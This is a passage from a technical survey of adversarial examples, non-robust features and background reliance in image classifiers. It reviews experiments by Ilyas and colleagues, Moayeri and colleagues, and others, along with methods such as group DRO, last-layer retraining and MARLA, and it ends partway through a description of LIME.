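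In these experiments, the activations in a network's second-to-last layer count as its features, because the network's output is a weighted sum of them. Ordinary training sets the weights by how well each feature predicts the label on unaltered images, so nothing in the process favours robust features.

### Images rebuilt from a network's activations

One of their datasets was meant to keep only the features that a robust network uses.

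1. Train a network adversarially. Write $g(x)$ for its activations on image $x$ in the last layer but one.
2. For each training image $x$, pick another training image $x_0$ at random, ignoring its label.
3. Starting from $x_0$, adjust the pixels little by little to find an image $x_r$ that minimises $\lVert g(x_r) - g(x)\rVert_2$. To the robust network, $x_r$ then looks much like $x$.
4. Give $x_r$ the label of $x$.
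5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way and test it on the original test images.

Whatever remains of $x_0$ is unrelated to the label because $x_0$ was chosen at random, so only the features that the robust network uses should predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in the first step. The results on CIFAR10, with attacks measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, were as follows.

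| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Accuracy under attack, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

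The network in the third row was trained without attacks, yet it kept 48.2% accuracy under the weaker attack. Some of the vulnerability of ordinary networks therefore comes from the data. The control images still look mostly like $x_0$, so a person would think many of them mislabelled, but a network trained on them classified 87.7% of normal test images correctly.

### Images whose labels look wrong

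The other dataset isolates non-robust features more directly. Take a picture of a dog and choose a target class $t$, such as "cat". Then find the altered picture

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x', t),$$

where $L$ is an ordinary network's loss when the label is $t$. The change is too small for a person to notice, but the network now classifies the picture as a cat. Label it "cat", do the same for every training image, and train a new network on the result. To a person, the new training set consists of pictures with wrong labels.

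Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. When they chose them at random, the visible animal was unrelated to the label. The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on the original CIFAR10 test images, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on the ImageNet animals, where guessing gives about 11%. One possible flaw is that the small changes might slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh showing that this could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

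Choosing targets by a fixed rule avoids the flaw. If the rule labels every dog "cat", a network that learns from the dog's shape will misclassify dogs in the test set. Learning the visible features now lowers test accuracy, but accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet animals. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the CIFAR10 experiments and reported accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

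This also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a single network. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images, as one would expect if the networks share non-robust features.

### The consequence for explanations

Ilyas and colleagues argue from these results that developers cannot get explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people without changing how they train the network. This is an argument against methods that only make explanations look sensible, for instance by smoothing them, because such methods hide predictive patterns that the network still uses but people cannot recognise.

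The experiments support the premise that networks can learn from such patterns, even when the visible features suggest a different label. They do not measure how much an ordinary network relies on the patterns when the visible features match the label. The conclusion is also a little too strong. "This network's answer depends on a faint pattern that a tiny change can reverse" is a faithful statement that anyone can understand. But a user cannot learn from it whether the pattern has anything to do with dogs, which she needs to know to decide whether the feature is spurious.

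### Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

In a published comment on the work, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network by exploiting its particular blind spots, but don't fool others trained in the same way. If every attack worked by adding a real feature of the target class, these examples should have fooled the other networks too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated his test on CIFAR10, and networks trained on these examples scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, about the level of guessing.

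The same paper estimates how common such attacks are. It compares the average output $\tilde f$ of four other networks on the original image and on the altered one:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\Vert\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance, $JS$, measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and $\rho$ is its average value for two unaltered images from the classes in question. A score near 0 means the change barely affected the other networks, so the attack used a blind spot, while a score near 1 means their outputs changed as if the image had changed class. The measure assumes that networks with different random starting points learn much the same features.

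On an ordinary network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% did with a budget of 8/255. Blind spots therefore matter most for very small changes, while at commonly used budgets nearly all successful attacks alter features that other networks share. This supports Ilyas and colleagues' account at those budgets, although the result covers only the attacks that the search finds.

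Adversarial training helped against both kinds of attack. It raised the average change needed to alter shared features from about 3 brightness steps to about 13. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights. It removed many blind spots and raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1%, but altering the shared features still took only about 3 steps. A network can therefore do better on a robustness test without using more robust features, at least when the test allows only small changes to the image.

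### Whether the features survive a change of training method

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that non-robust features are useful only for one kind of training. They compared four:

- supervised learning, which uses labels
- contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image
- masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches
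- diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise

The last three methods do not use labels. After training, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations and tested it on normal images. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method trained on the original images, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the feature's true usefulness.

On CIFAR10, this ratio was 0.79 for images rebuilt from a robust network and 0.31 for images rebuilt from an ordinary one. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection, the non-robust images had a ratio of 0.65 under supervised learning but only 0.07 under contrastive learning. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method.

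The measurements show that non-robust features are less general than robust ones, but not that non-robust features are irrelevant to the label. A method trained without labels learns whatever helps it match, complete or clean up images. In the non-robust images, that is mostly the visible content, which is unrelated to the label. The method may fail to learn a faint pattern even when the pattern is a real sign of the class, just as a network trained to fill in missing patches of an X-ray might fail to learn a faint sign of disease.

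Li and colleagues also question the robustness of networks trained on the rebuilt images. In one test with a stronger set of attacks and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, such a network had only 12.4% accuracy. They infer that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a similar gap at a budget of 8/255, with 2.0% accuracy compared with 61.6% after adversarial training, but explains it differently. Most of the successful attacks altered shared features, so the network was again relying on non-robust features. Rebuilding an image from a robust network does not remove non-robust features, apparently because they make up part of the robust ones.

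### Whether fragile patterns belong to recognisable objects

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested this overlap by training networks on the relabelled images, so that they would learn non-robust features, and evaluating them on the images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks' accuracy would be no better than chance.

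With random targets, they scored 21% to 23% on the CIFAR10 images rebuilt from robust networks, about twice what guessing would give. With the fixed rule, which should push accuracy below guessing, they scored 11% to 14%. The evidence from the ImageNet animals is stronger, since even the fixed rule gave 22% to 24%, compared with 11% for guessing. Springer and colleagues suggest that some non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. However, the rebuilt images may retain separate non-robust patterns, which could account for some of the overlap.

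If Springer and colleagues are right, some non-robust features are not spurious. A dog's nose, for example, is a core feature even if a small change to its texture can fool a network.

The relabelled images show that these patterns are more than random noise, but the patterns need not be properties of the objects in the picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, adds a third category, the artefact, which is a predictive pattern created by the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph gives good information about where the sun is, but someone standing in the scene would find no flare there. Similarly, approximating a signal with a sum of smooth waves produces an overshoot beside every sudden jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal.

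The patterns might instead be real properties that people cannot perceive. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Someone who dismissed those contrasts as invisible would miss something that matters to the birds.

Predictive success does not show which properties a model should rely on, a problem Buckner connects to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald observed so far fits both "green" and "grue", but after that date a green emerald would be green and a grue one would be blue. W. V. Quine replied that evolution gave people a sense of which properties to rely on, because tracking them helped their ancestors survive. A neural network has no such history, so it may rely on different properties, which could be better or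 worse than the ones people use.

Buckner proposes three ways to make progress: find out which design choices produce which artefacts, check whether a pattern appears under many different methods, and test whether intervening on it has the expected effects. Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods resembles the second. But agreement between methods would not reveal that a feature of their shared dataset is spurious. For example, every method could find the sensor noise from the camera that took most of the wolf pictures, because the noise is really in the images. Intervention is a better test for spurious features like this one, because changing the camera changes the noise without changing the animal.

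### Gradients that look like the object

The gradients of robust networks also look different from those of ordinary ones. The gradient of a class score has one number for each pixel, so researchers can draw it as a picture. An ordinary network's gradient usually looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the gradients of adversarially trained networks show recognisable parts of the object, although the training does not explicitly optimise for this.

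Ilyas and colleagues give a simple mathematical account. Suppose the images of two classes are normally distributed around the means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with covariance $\Sigma$. The best ordinary classifier has its gradient in the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which gives a large weight to any feature with little noise, however small the feature is. For small enough $\ell_2$ budgets, robust training finds the same means but replaces the covariance with

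$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ falls as the attack budget grows.

If two features have the same mean but variances of 1 and 0.01, the ordinary classifier gives the less noisy feature 100 times the weight of the other. With $\lambda = 10$, the robust classifier gives it about 9 times the weight. This brings the robust classifier's gradient closer in direction to $\mu$, the difference between the average images of the two classes, which is more likely to look like something recognizable. But if the classes were wolves in snow and dogs on grass, that difference would include the snow and grass as well as the animals.

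Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured the resemblance. For a classifier with score $\Psi$, they define the alignment between an image and its gradient as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\lVert\nabla\Psi(x)\rVert}.$$

For a linear classifier with no constant term, $\alpha(x)$ equals the size of the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes its prediction. Such a classifier can be hard to fool only if its weights resemble the images.

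Neural networks are not linear, so Etmann and colleagues trained a series of increasingly robust networks by strengthening the penalty on the gradient. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, but on handwritten digits it rose and then levelled off. They attribute the difference to the constants inside a network, which can make an answer harder to change without making the gradient look more like the image. In the digit networks, the contribution of these constants grew suddenly at about the point where alignment levelled off.

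The relation also did not hold for individual images. Within a single ImageNet network, how closely a gradient matched its image had no visible correlation with how hard that image was to attack. A user therefore cannot conclude from a clear gradient for one photograph that the network's answer for that photograph is robust.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of interpretability. Black pixels have the value zero, so they add nothing to $\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle$, even though an empty space can distinguish one digit from another. More importantly for spurious features, the measure compares the gradient with the whole picture, so matching the background counts toward alignment as much as matching the animal.

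Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a fuller explanation. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and mathematicians call such a set a manifold. Some small changes to a photograph lead to another realistic photograph, while most just add something like static. Let $P_x$ project a change onto the realistic directions. The gradient of a score $f$ lies close to these directions if

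$$\frac{\lVert \nabla f(x) - P_x\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2} \le \rho$$

for a small $\rho$. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random changes, this is equivalent to the network being much less sensitive to static than to realistic changes.

They also suggest why robust training produces this. A network has to respond to some realistic changes to tell the classes apart, but responding to static does not help it on realistic images. A penalty on sensitivity therefore removes the response to static first. This argument is not a proof, but their experiments on CIFAR10 support it. As they increased the penalty, the networks became less sensitive to static and their gradients came to resemble those of a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Beyond a certain point, the networks also stopped responding to realistic changes. Accuracy then fell steeply and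 the gradients became less recognisable again, so the most robust network did not have the clearest gradients.

### What a clear gradient says about the features

Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of it. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie entirely in the signal. In an experiment, they added the letter "A" to pictures of digits, where it had nothing to do with the label. Both an ordinary and a robust network were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust one.

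This is encouraging, but the letter did not correlate with the label in training, so it was not a spurious feature. If snow predicts wolves in the training data, then by this definition snow is part of the signal. In their example of cats and dogs, Srinivas and colleagues assume that the background is unrelated to the animal, and they note that with many varied classes there may be no distractor at all. A network could therefore have clear, recognisable gradients and still rely on the background.

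A noisy gradient can be as faithful as a clear one. In both ordinary and robustly trained networks, the gradient correctly describes the response to very small changes in the input, so the noise in an ordinary network's gradient accurately shows what that network responds to. Robust training changes the network being explained. Where it makes the network more nearly linear, as it seemed to in Etmann and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, it may also make the gradient accurate over a wider range of changes.

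Robust training may make a spurious feature easier for a person inspecting the model to notice, even if it doesn't make the network less likely to use that feature. For example, a person who sees a clear outline of a snowbank can tell that the network uses the snow rather than the animal, which they could not tell from noise.

### Using explanations to train robust networks

Some researchers have tried the reverse, improving explanations to gain robustness. Srinivas and colleagues cite Roy Ganz and colleagues, who found that training a network to have recognisable gradients can make it more robust. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) instead uses LIME, which scores parts of an image by fitting a simple linear model to a network's outputs on partly masked copies. The paper's procedure starts with an ordinary network and repeats four steps.

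1. Compute LIME scores for the training images.
2. Flag a feature as spurious if it has a high score that a reference network, a ResNet-50, does not support, if the output is too sensitive to it, or if its score varies too much when the image changes slightly.
3. Mask the flagged features in the images.
4. Retrain the network on a combined loss, $L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$.

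The loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss, the loss on adversarial examples, and a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the flagged features. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ weight the last two terms.

On CIFAR10, the refined network kept 71.4% accuracy under a multi-step attack with a budget of 0.01, compared with 44.1% for the baseline. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, it kept 42.0%, compared with 23.1%. Wang and colleagues also attacked images already altered by noise, blur or weather effects. Under the same attack, the refined network averaged 84.8% on these images, compared with 50.5% for the baseline, although it reached only 34.3% in fog. The averages are hard to interpret because both networks scored higher on the altered images than on the clean ones.

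The gains are large, but the procedure includes adversarial training, which improves robustness by itself. The results compare the refined network only with the baseline, not with a network that had adversarial training alone, so they do not show how much the explanations contributed.

Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the change needed to fool the refined network. The derivation assumes that the network's sensitivity to each flagged feature is small and then treats it as zero, but many small sensitivities can add up. If 2,000 pixel values each have a gradient of 0.01, an attacker can have as much effect by changing all of them as by changing a single value with a gradient of 20 by the same amount. The attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem also succeeds by shifting thousands of weak features at once.

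The definition of "spurious" is also a problem because two of its three criteria, sensitivity and instability, concern how easily small changes affect a feature, and a core feature such as fine fur texture could meet both. Only the comparison with the ResNet-50 addresses whether a feature is relevant, and it relies on another network instead of a person's judgement. If the ResNet-50 also uses snow to recognise wolves, the comparison will count snow as relevant.

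## Benchmark comparisons of how far robust classifiers rely on backgrounds

If adversarial training made networks rely on core features, a robust network should lose less accuracy than an ordinary one when the background of a photograph stops matching the object. Moayeri and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite. They tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, ten ResNet18s and ten ResNet50s. For each size, five networks were trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, with budgets from 0.25 to 5, and five against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. An ordinary network of each size served as the baseline.

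### Photographs with changed backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues first compared two collections of difficult images. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and similar damage added across the whole picture, so each object still has its usual background. ObjectNet consists of photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. This variation breaks many of the correlations in ImageNet.

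Robust networks are less accurate even on undamaged photographs, so the comparison used the ratio of each network's accuracy on the difficult images to its accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-C this ratio was about the same for robust and ordinary networks, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the robust ones. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that robust networks do worse specifically when spurious correlations no longer hold. ObjectNet is an imperfect test of this, because a chair photographed from an odd angle also has an unfamiliar shape.

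Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The new background comes from another picture of the same class in one version, Mixed-Same, and from a randomly chosen class in another, Mixed-Rand. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, shows how much accuracy a network loses when the background stops indicating the class. As a share of each network's Mixed-Same accuracy, the gap was 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50 and 18.9% for the ResNet50 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of size up to 5.

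Waterbirds is a simpler and more extreme case, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, which was made by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land. Moayeri and colleagues kept each ImageNet network fixed, trained a new last layer on these pictures, and compared the network's test accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

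### Noise on the object and around it

Another way to find out what a network uses is to damage one part of the picture and see how much accuracy falls. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, hired workers to outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, a collection called RIVAL10. They then added random noise either to the object or to everything around it. If $a_{\text{obj}}$ is a network's accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{\text{bg}}$ its accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two, its relative foreground sensitivity is

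$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, which allows a fair comparison between networks that differ in how well they tolerate noise. A network that scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A lower value means the network depends relatively more on the background.

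Moayeri and colleagues calculated this for their twenty networks. They also ran a similar test on Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the core regions of images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The four tests gave the following results.

| Test | $\ell_2$-trained networks | $\ell_\infty$-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Background gap on ImageNet-9 | Larger than the baselines in 9 of 10 | Larger in 5 of 10 |
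| Gap on Waterbirds | Larger than the baseline in all 10 | Larger in 6 of 10 |
| Sensitivity to the object, RIVAL10 | Fell as the budget rose | Fell |
| Sensitivity to core regions, Salient ImageNet-1M | Fell as the budget rose | No consistent fall |

The evidence against $\ell_2$ training is consistent, and the gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds generally grew with the attack budget. The evidence on $\ell_\infty$ training is mixed. In Moayeri and colleagues' theory, $\ell_\infty$ training increases reliance on a spurious feature only if the feature is large in scale, which they suggest explains the difference between the two noise tests. An attacker has to change a background a lot to make it resemble that of another class when there are ten very different classes, but a small change may be enough when there are 1,000 classes and many backgrounds are alike.

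Noise tests also have a weakness. A photograph with a patch of heavy static is unlike anything in the network's training data, so accuracy may drop partly because the image is unfamiliar rather than because useful information is lost.

### A spurious cue that raises accuracy under attack

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the common claim that networks are vulnerable to attack because they rely on spurious features. They added a colour cue to CIFAR10 by making most pictures from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and giving a minority the opposite tint. They then trained ResNet18 networks in the ordinary way on versions with different proportions of majority to minority, and attacked each network on test images tinted in the same proportions.

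The stronger the correlation between tint and class, the more accurate the network was under attack. The tint also helped on unattacked images, but the advantage under attack was up to four times as large. A second experiment with brightness instead of colour showed the same pattern.

This happens because the tint is too strong for the attacker to remove. It raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 of 255 brightness steps. An attacker limited to 8 steps can hide the fine details that distinguish a cat from a dog, but the tint remains and still narrows ten classes down to five.

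The networks in this experiment had no adversarial training, so Moayeri and colleagues ran a further test on the robust networks with ImageNet-9 backgrounds. They tuned each network either on Mixed-Same, where the background indicates the class, or on Mixed-Rand, where it does not, and tested it on images of the same kind. Informative backgrounds raised accuracy in every case, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack.

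This is a serious problem for anyone who trusts a model because it is accurate under attack. If the attacked test images contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, a model can get a better robustness score by relying on that correlation.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Robust networks' lower accuracy might alone enlarge their background gaps. The ordinary ResNet50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet test images correctly, and the one trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget classified 56.1% correctly. Xiao and colleagues found that among ordinary networks, the less accurate ones tend to have larger gaps. MobileNet, a small network not trained to resist attacks, had an ImageNet accuracy of 67.9% and scored 69.7% on Mixed-Same and 56.1% on Mixed-Rand. Its gap was 19.5% of its Mixed-Same accuracy, slightly more than the 18.9% for the robust ResNet50.

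But accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Each $\ell_2$ budget had an $\ell_\infty$ counterpart that produced a network of about the same accuracy (62.8% and 63.9% for one pair of ResNet50s), but the $\ell_2$ networks showed the effect more strongly. The ResNet50 with the smallest $\ell_2$ budget was only 1.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one but had a larger gap on Waterbirds. In Moayeri, Pope and colleagues' earlier noise tests, every network scored above 90% on RIVAL10 pictures without added noise, and the adversarially trained ResNets still depended more on the background than ordinary ResNets did.

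The Waterbirds and RIVAL10 results have a different problem. In both tests, the researchers froze the ImageNet network and trained a new last layer, so the results depend partly on what that layer learned from the new data. In the Waterbirds training data, the background strongly predicted the label. A large gap on Waterbirds therefore shows that the background was easier to use than the bird, given the frozen network's features, but not that the original ImageNet classifier relied on backgrounds. ImageNet-9, ObjectNet and Salient ImageNet-1M avoid this problem because they use each network's original last layer.

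All twenty networks also belong to one family of designs. Moayeri and colleagues found the same overall pattern in 21 more networks of six other designs, but these were all convolutional networks too, which combine information from small overlapping patches of an image. In some of the added cases, $\ell_\infty$ training seemed to reduce reliance on spurious features compared with ordinary training, which is consistent with Wang, Pan and Wang's analysis.

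### Natural photographs, transformers and large pretrained models

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) sorts photographs already in ImageNet instead of pasting in backgrounds or adding noise. People looked at the images that most strongly activated each important unit of an adversarially trained network, along with heat maps. They judged 5,000 pairs of a unit and a class and marked 630, across 357 classes, as spurious. The method then ranks the images in each class by how strongly they activate the spurious units, so an otter in rippling water ranks higher than one on land.

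The comparison covered 89 models and used the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test images of each class. Every model was 10 to 30 points less accurate on the low-ranked images, which lacked the spurious cues. Adversarially trained models did worse on these images than their accuracy on the high-ranked ones would predict. CLIP, a family of models trained on a very large collection of captioned images, did better than predicted.

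This extends the finding to natural photographs but is not an independent replication, because the two studies share authors. The test may also be somewhat unfair to robust models, because the researchers used a robust network to select the cues, and other robust networks may be especially likely to use the same ones. The researchers partly address this concern by showing that very different models tend to do badly on the same classes. The difference in accuracy between high- and low-ranked images varied about three times as much across classes as across models, so the training data seem to matter more than the training method.

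CLIP did much worse in the noise tests, where it relied relatively more on backgrounds than models trained with labels did. The two kinds of test can therefore give different results for the same family of models, perhaps because tolerating noise and classifying objects without a familiar background are different abilities. Adversarially trained ResNets did badly on both, which makes the finding about them more credible.

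Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare all of them with one another, have become the main alternative to convolutional networks. Unusually, the transformers without adversarial training in the noise tests became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise grew heavier. However, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, report that vision transformers often lose accuracy under distribution shift because they rely on cues such as backgrounds. They use a feature attribution method during training, rewarding the transformer when its heat maps highlight meaningful parts, such as a bird's long beak or wings, and penalising it when they highlight the background. This improved accuracy on five collections of shifted images, and guidance by parts worked better than guidance by an outline of the whole object.

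### Possible benefits of robust features

These results do not show that robust networks learn worse features in general. Moayeri and colleagues cite work by Hadi Salman and colleagues, who published the twenty networks. In that work, features from adversarial training gave better accuracy than ordinary features when developers adapted a network to a new task, even though the robust network was less accurate on the original task. However, accuracy on a new task is also an ordinary test score, so it can benefit from any background correlation in the new data.

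Adversarial training might also reduce a network's reliance on texture, since a small change to an image can reverse a fine texture more easily than an outline. Researchers measure this reliance with images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. An ordinary ResNet50 classifies only 21.4% of such images by shape, while people usually go by shape. A stronger preference for shape would make a network more like a person in this respect, but the network could still rely on the background, which also contains shapes.

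A network's preference for shape or texture is also a poor guide to what it has learned. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined a ResNet50 trained partly on images with altered textures to encourage it to use shape. It followed the shape in 20.5% of cases, slightly less than the ordinary network, but was more accurate on damaged and redrawn images. They suggest that it had learned good shape features but that its last layer gave more weight to texture.

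### Training for the worst-off group

Other methods deal with spurious features directly. Sagawa and colleagues divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. Waterbirds has four: each kind of bird on each background. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, minimises the average loss in whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(x,y;\theta)\big],$$

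where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but the worst case is over groups of real examples instead of small changes to the pixels, so it covers a change of background from land to water.

The training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. Examples from groups with large weights have more influence on the network's parameters.

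Group DRO alone reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst test group, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. The gain was limited because a large network can memorise all its training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the training loss in every group falls to nearly zero and the method has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented memorisation by adding a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with ordinary training, which fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. Small groups tend to do worse on new images than in training, and an extra allowance for this raised group DRO's accuracy to 90.5%.

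After a wider search over settings, the final worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy, weighted towards the common groups, fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 93.5% with group DRO, as expected when a network relies less on a cue that is usually right.

The cost is that someone has to know the spurious feature in advance and label it in every training image.

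### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that much less may be necessary. They trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds and tested it on the same birds against different backgrounds. Its accuracy in the worst group was 73.8% on the original backgrounds and 93.7% on plain grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Even when every training picture had a matching background, the network scored 38.4% on the original backgrounds and 94% on grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

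Their method, deep feature reweighting, follows from this.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Take a small set of images in which every group is equally common.
4. Train a new last layer on these images, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore unhelpful features.

On Waterbirds, this method raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method needs background labels only for the validation set, the images that developers set aside for choosing settings.

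The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which might be where their bird features came from. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on artificial images. The top half of each image showed a simple digit, the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed a harder image, the core feature. When the digit always matched the label, the networks ignored the bottom half and scored 0% in the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the core feature with high accuracy when that feature was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did less well with photographs of cars and trucks. The method can therefore fail when the core feature is much harder to learn than a spurious feature that perfectly predicts the label.

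Given these results, the robust networks in the Waterbirds test may contain good features of the birds too, in which case a last layer trained on balanced pictures might close much of the gap. *Spuriosity Rankings* offers some support for this. It retrained the last layers of five ImageNet models, one of them adversarially trained, on the 100 lowest-ranked training images in each class. The difference in accuracy between images with and without spurious cues shrank to less than 5 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points.

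### When nobody has labelled the groups

Many later methods are designed to work without group labels. *Just Train Twice* trains one network, finds the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network that gives those images more weight. Those images should include many in which the spurious feature is misleading. But Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all such methods still use group labels to choose their settings.

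In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on GRACE, an international registry of heart patients. Ordinary training reached 93.3% accuracy in the worst group. Just Train Twice reached 90.2% when all the groups were available for choosing its settings, but only 67.2% when none were. A method that does well on Waterbirds can therefore considerably reduce worst-group accuracy on other data.

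They also prove that training for the worst-off group does not protect a group that nobody has listed. In any population with at least two groups, there is at least one group whose omission means that either ordinary training already does as well as group DRO on the remaining groups, or some solution that is best for those groups is worse for the omitted one than ordinary training.

The paper's own method, MARLA, needs no group labels. It takes held-out examples where an ordinary network assigns a low probability to the right answer, and finds the few directions along which the network's activations for these examples vary most. It then corrects the network's output only along those directions.

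| Method | Background labels needed | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | All training and validation images | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Validation images | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| MARLA (Gourabathina and colleagues) | None | 69.1% | 90.1% |

The figures for ordinary training differ because each team trained its own baseline. Labels are now almost unnecessary on Waterbirds, but this dataset has a single, well-known spurious feature. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, MARLA raised accuracy in the worst group from 41.7% to 75.3% without labels, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. MARLA also works only if the held-out examples include the cases that the network gets wrong, and it cannot restore a core feature that the network never learned.

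## Tests of explanation methods on models with planted spurious features

Most methods for correcting a network's reliance on backgrounds require someone to identify the background as the problem first. Explanation methods are supposed to help with this, but they are hard to check. If a heat map highlights the snow behind a wolf, either the network uses the snow or the map is wrong, and nobody can tell which without already knowing what the network uses. Experimenters therefore plant a spurious feature in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and test whether an explanation exposes it.

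### How the methods compute an explanation

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a single prediction by experimenting on the model.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts removed, and record the model's output for each copy.
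3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
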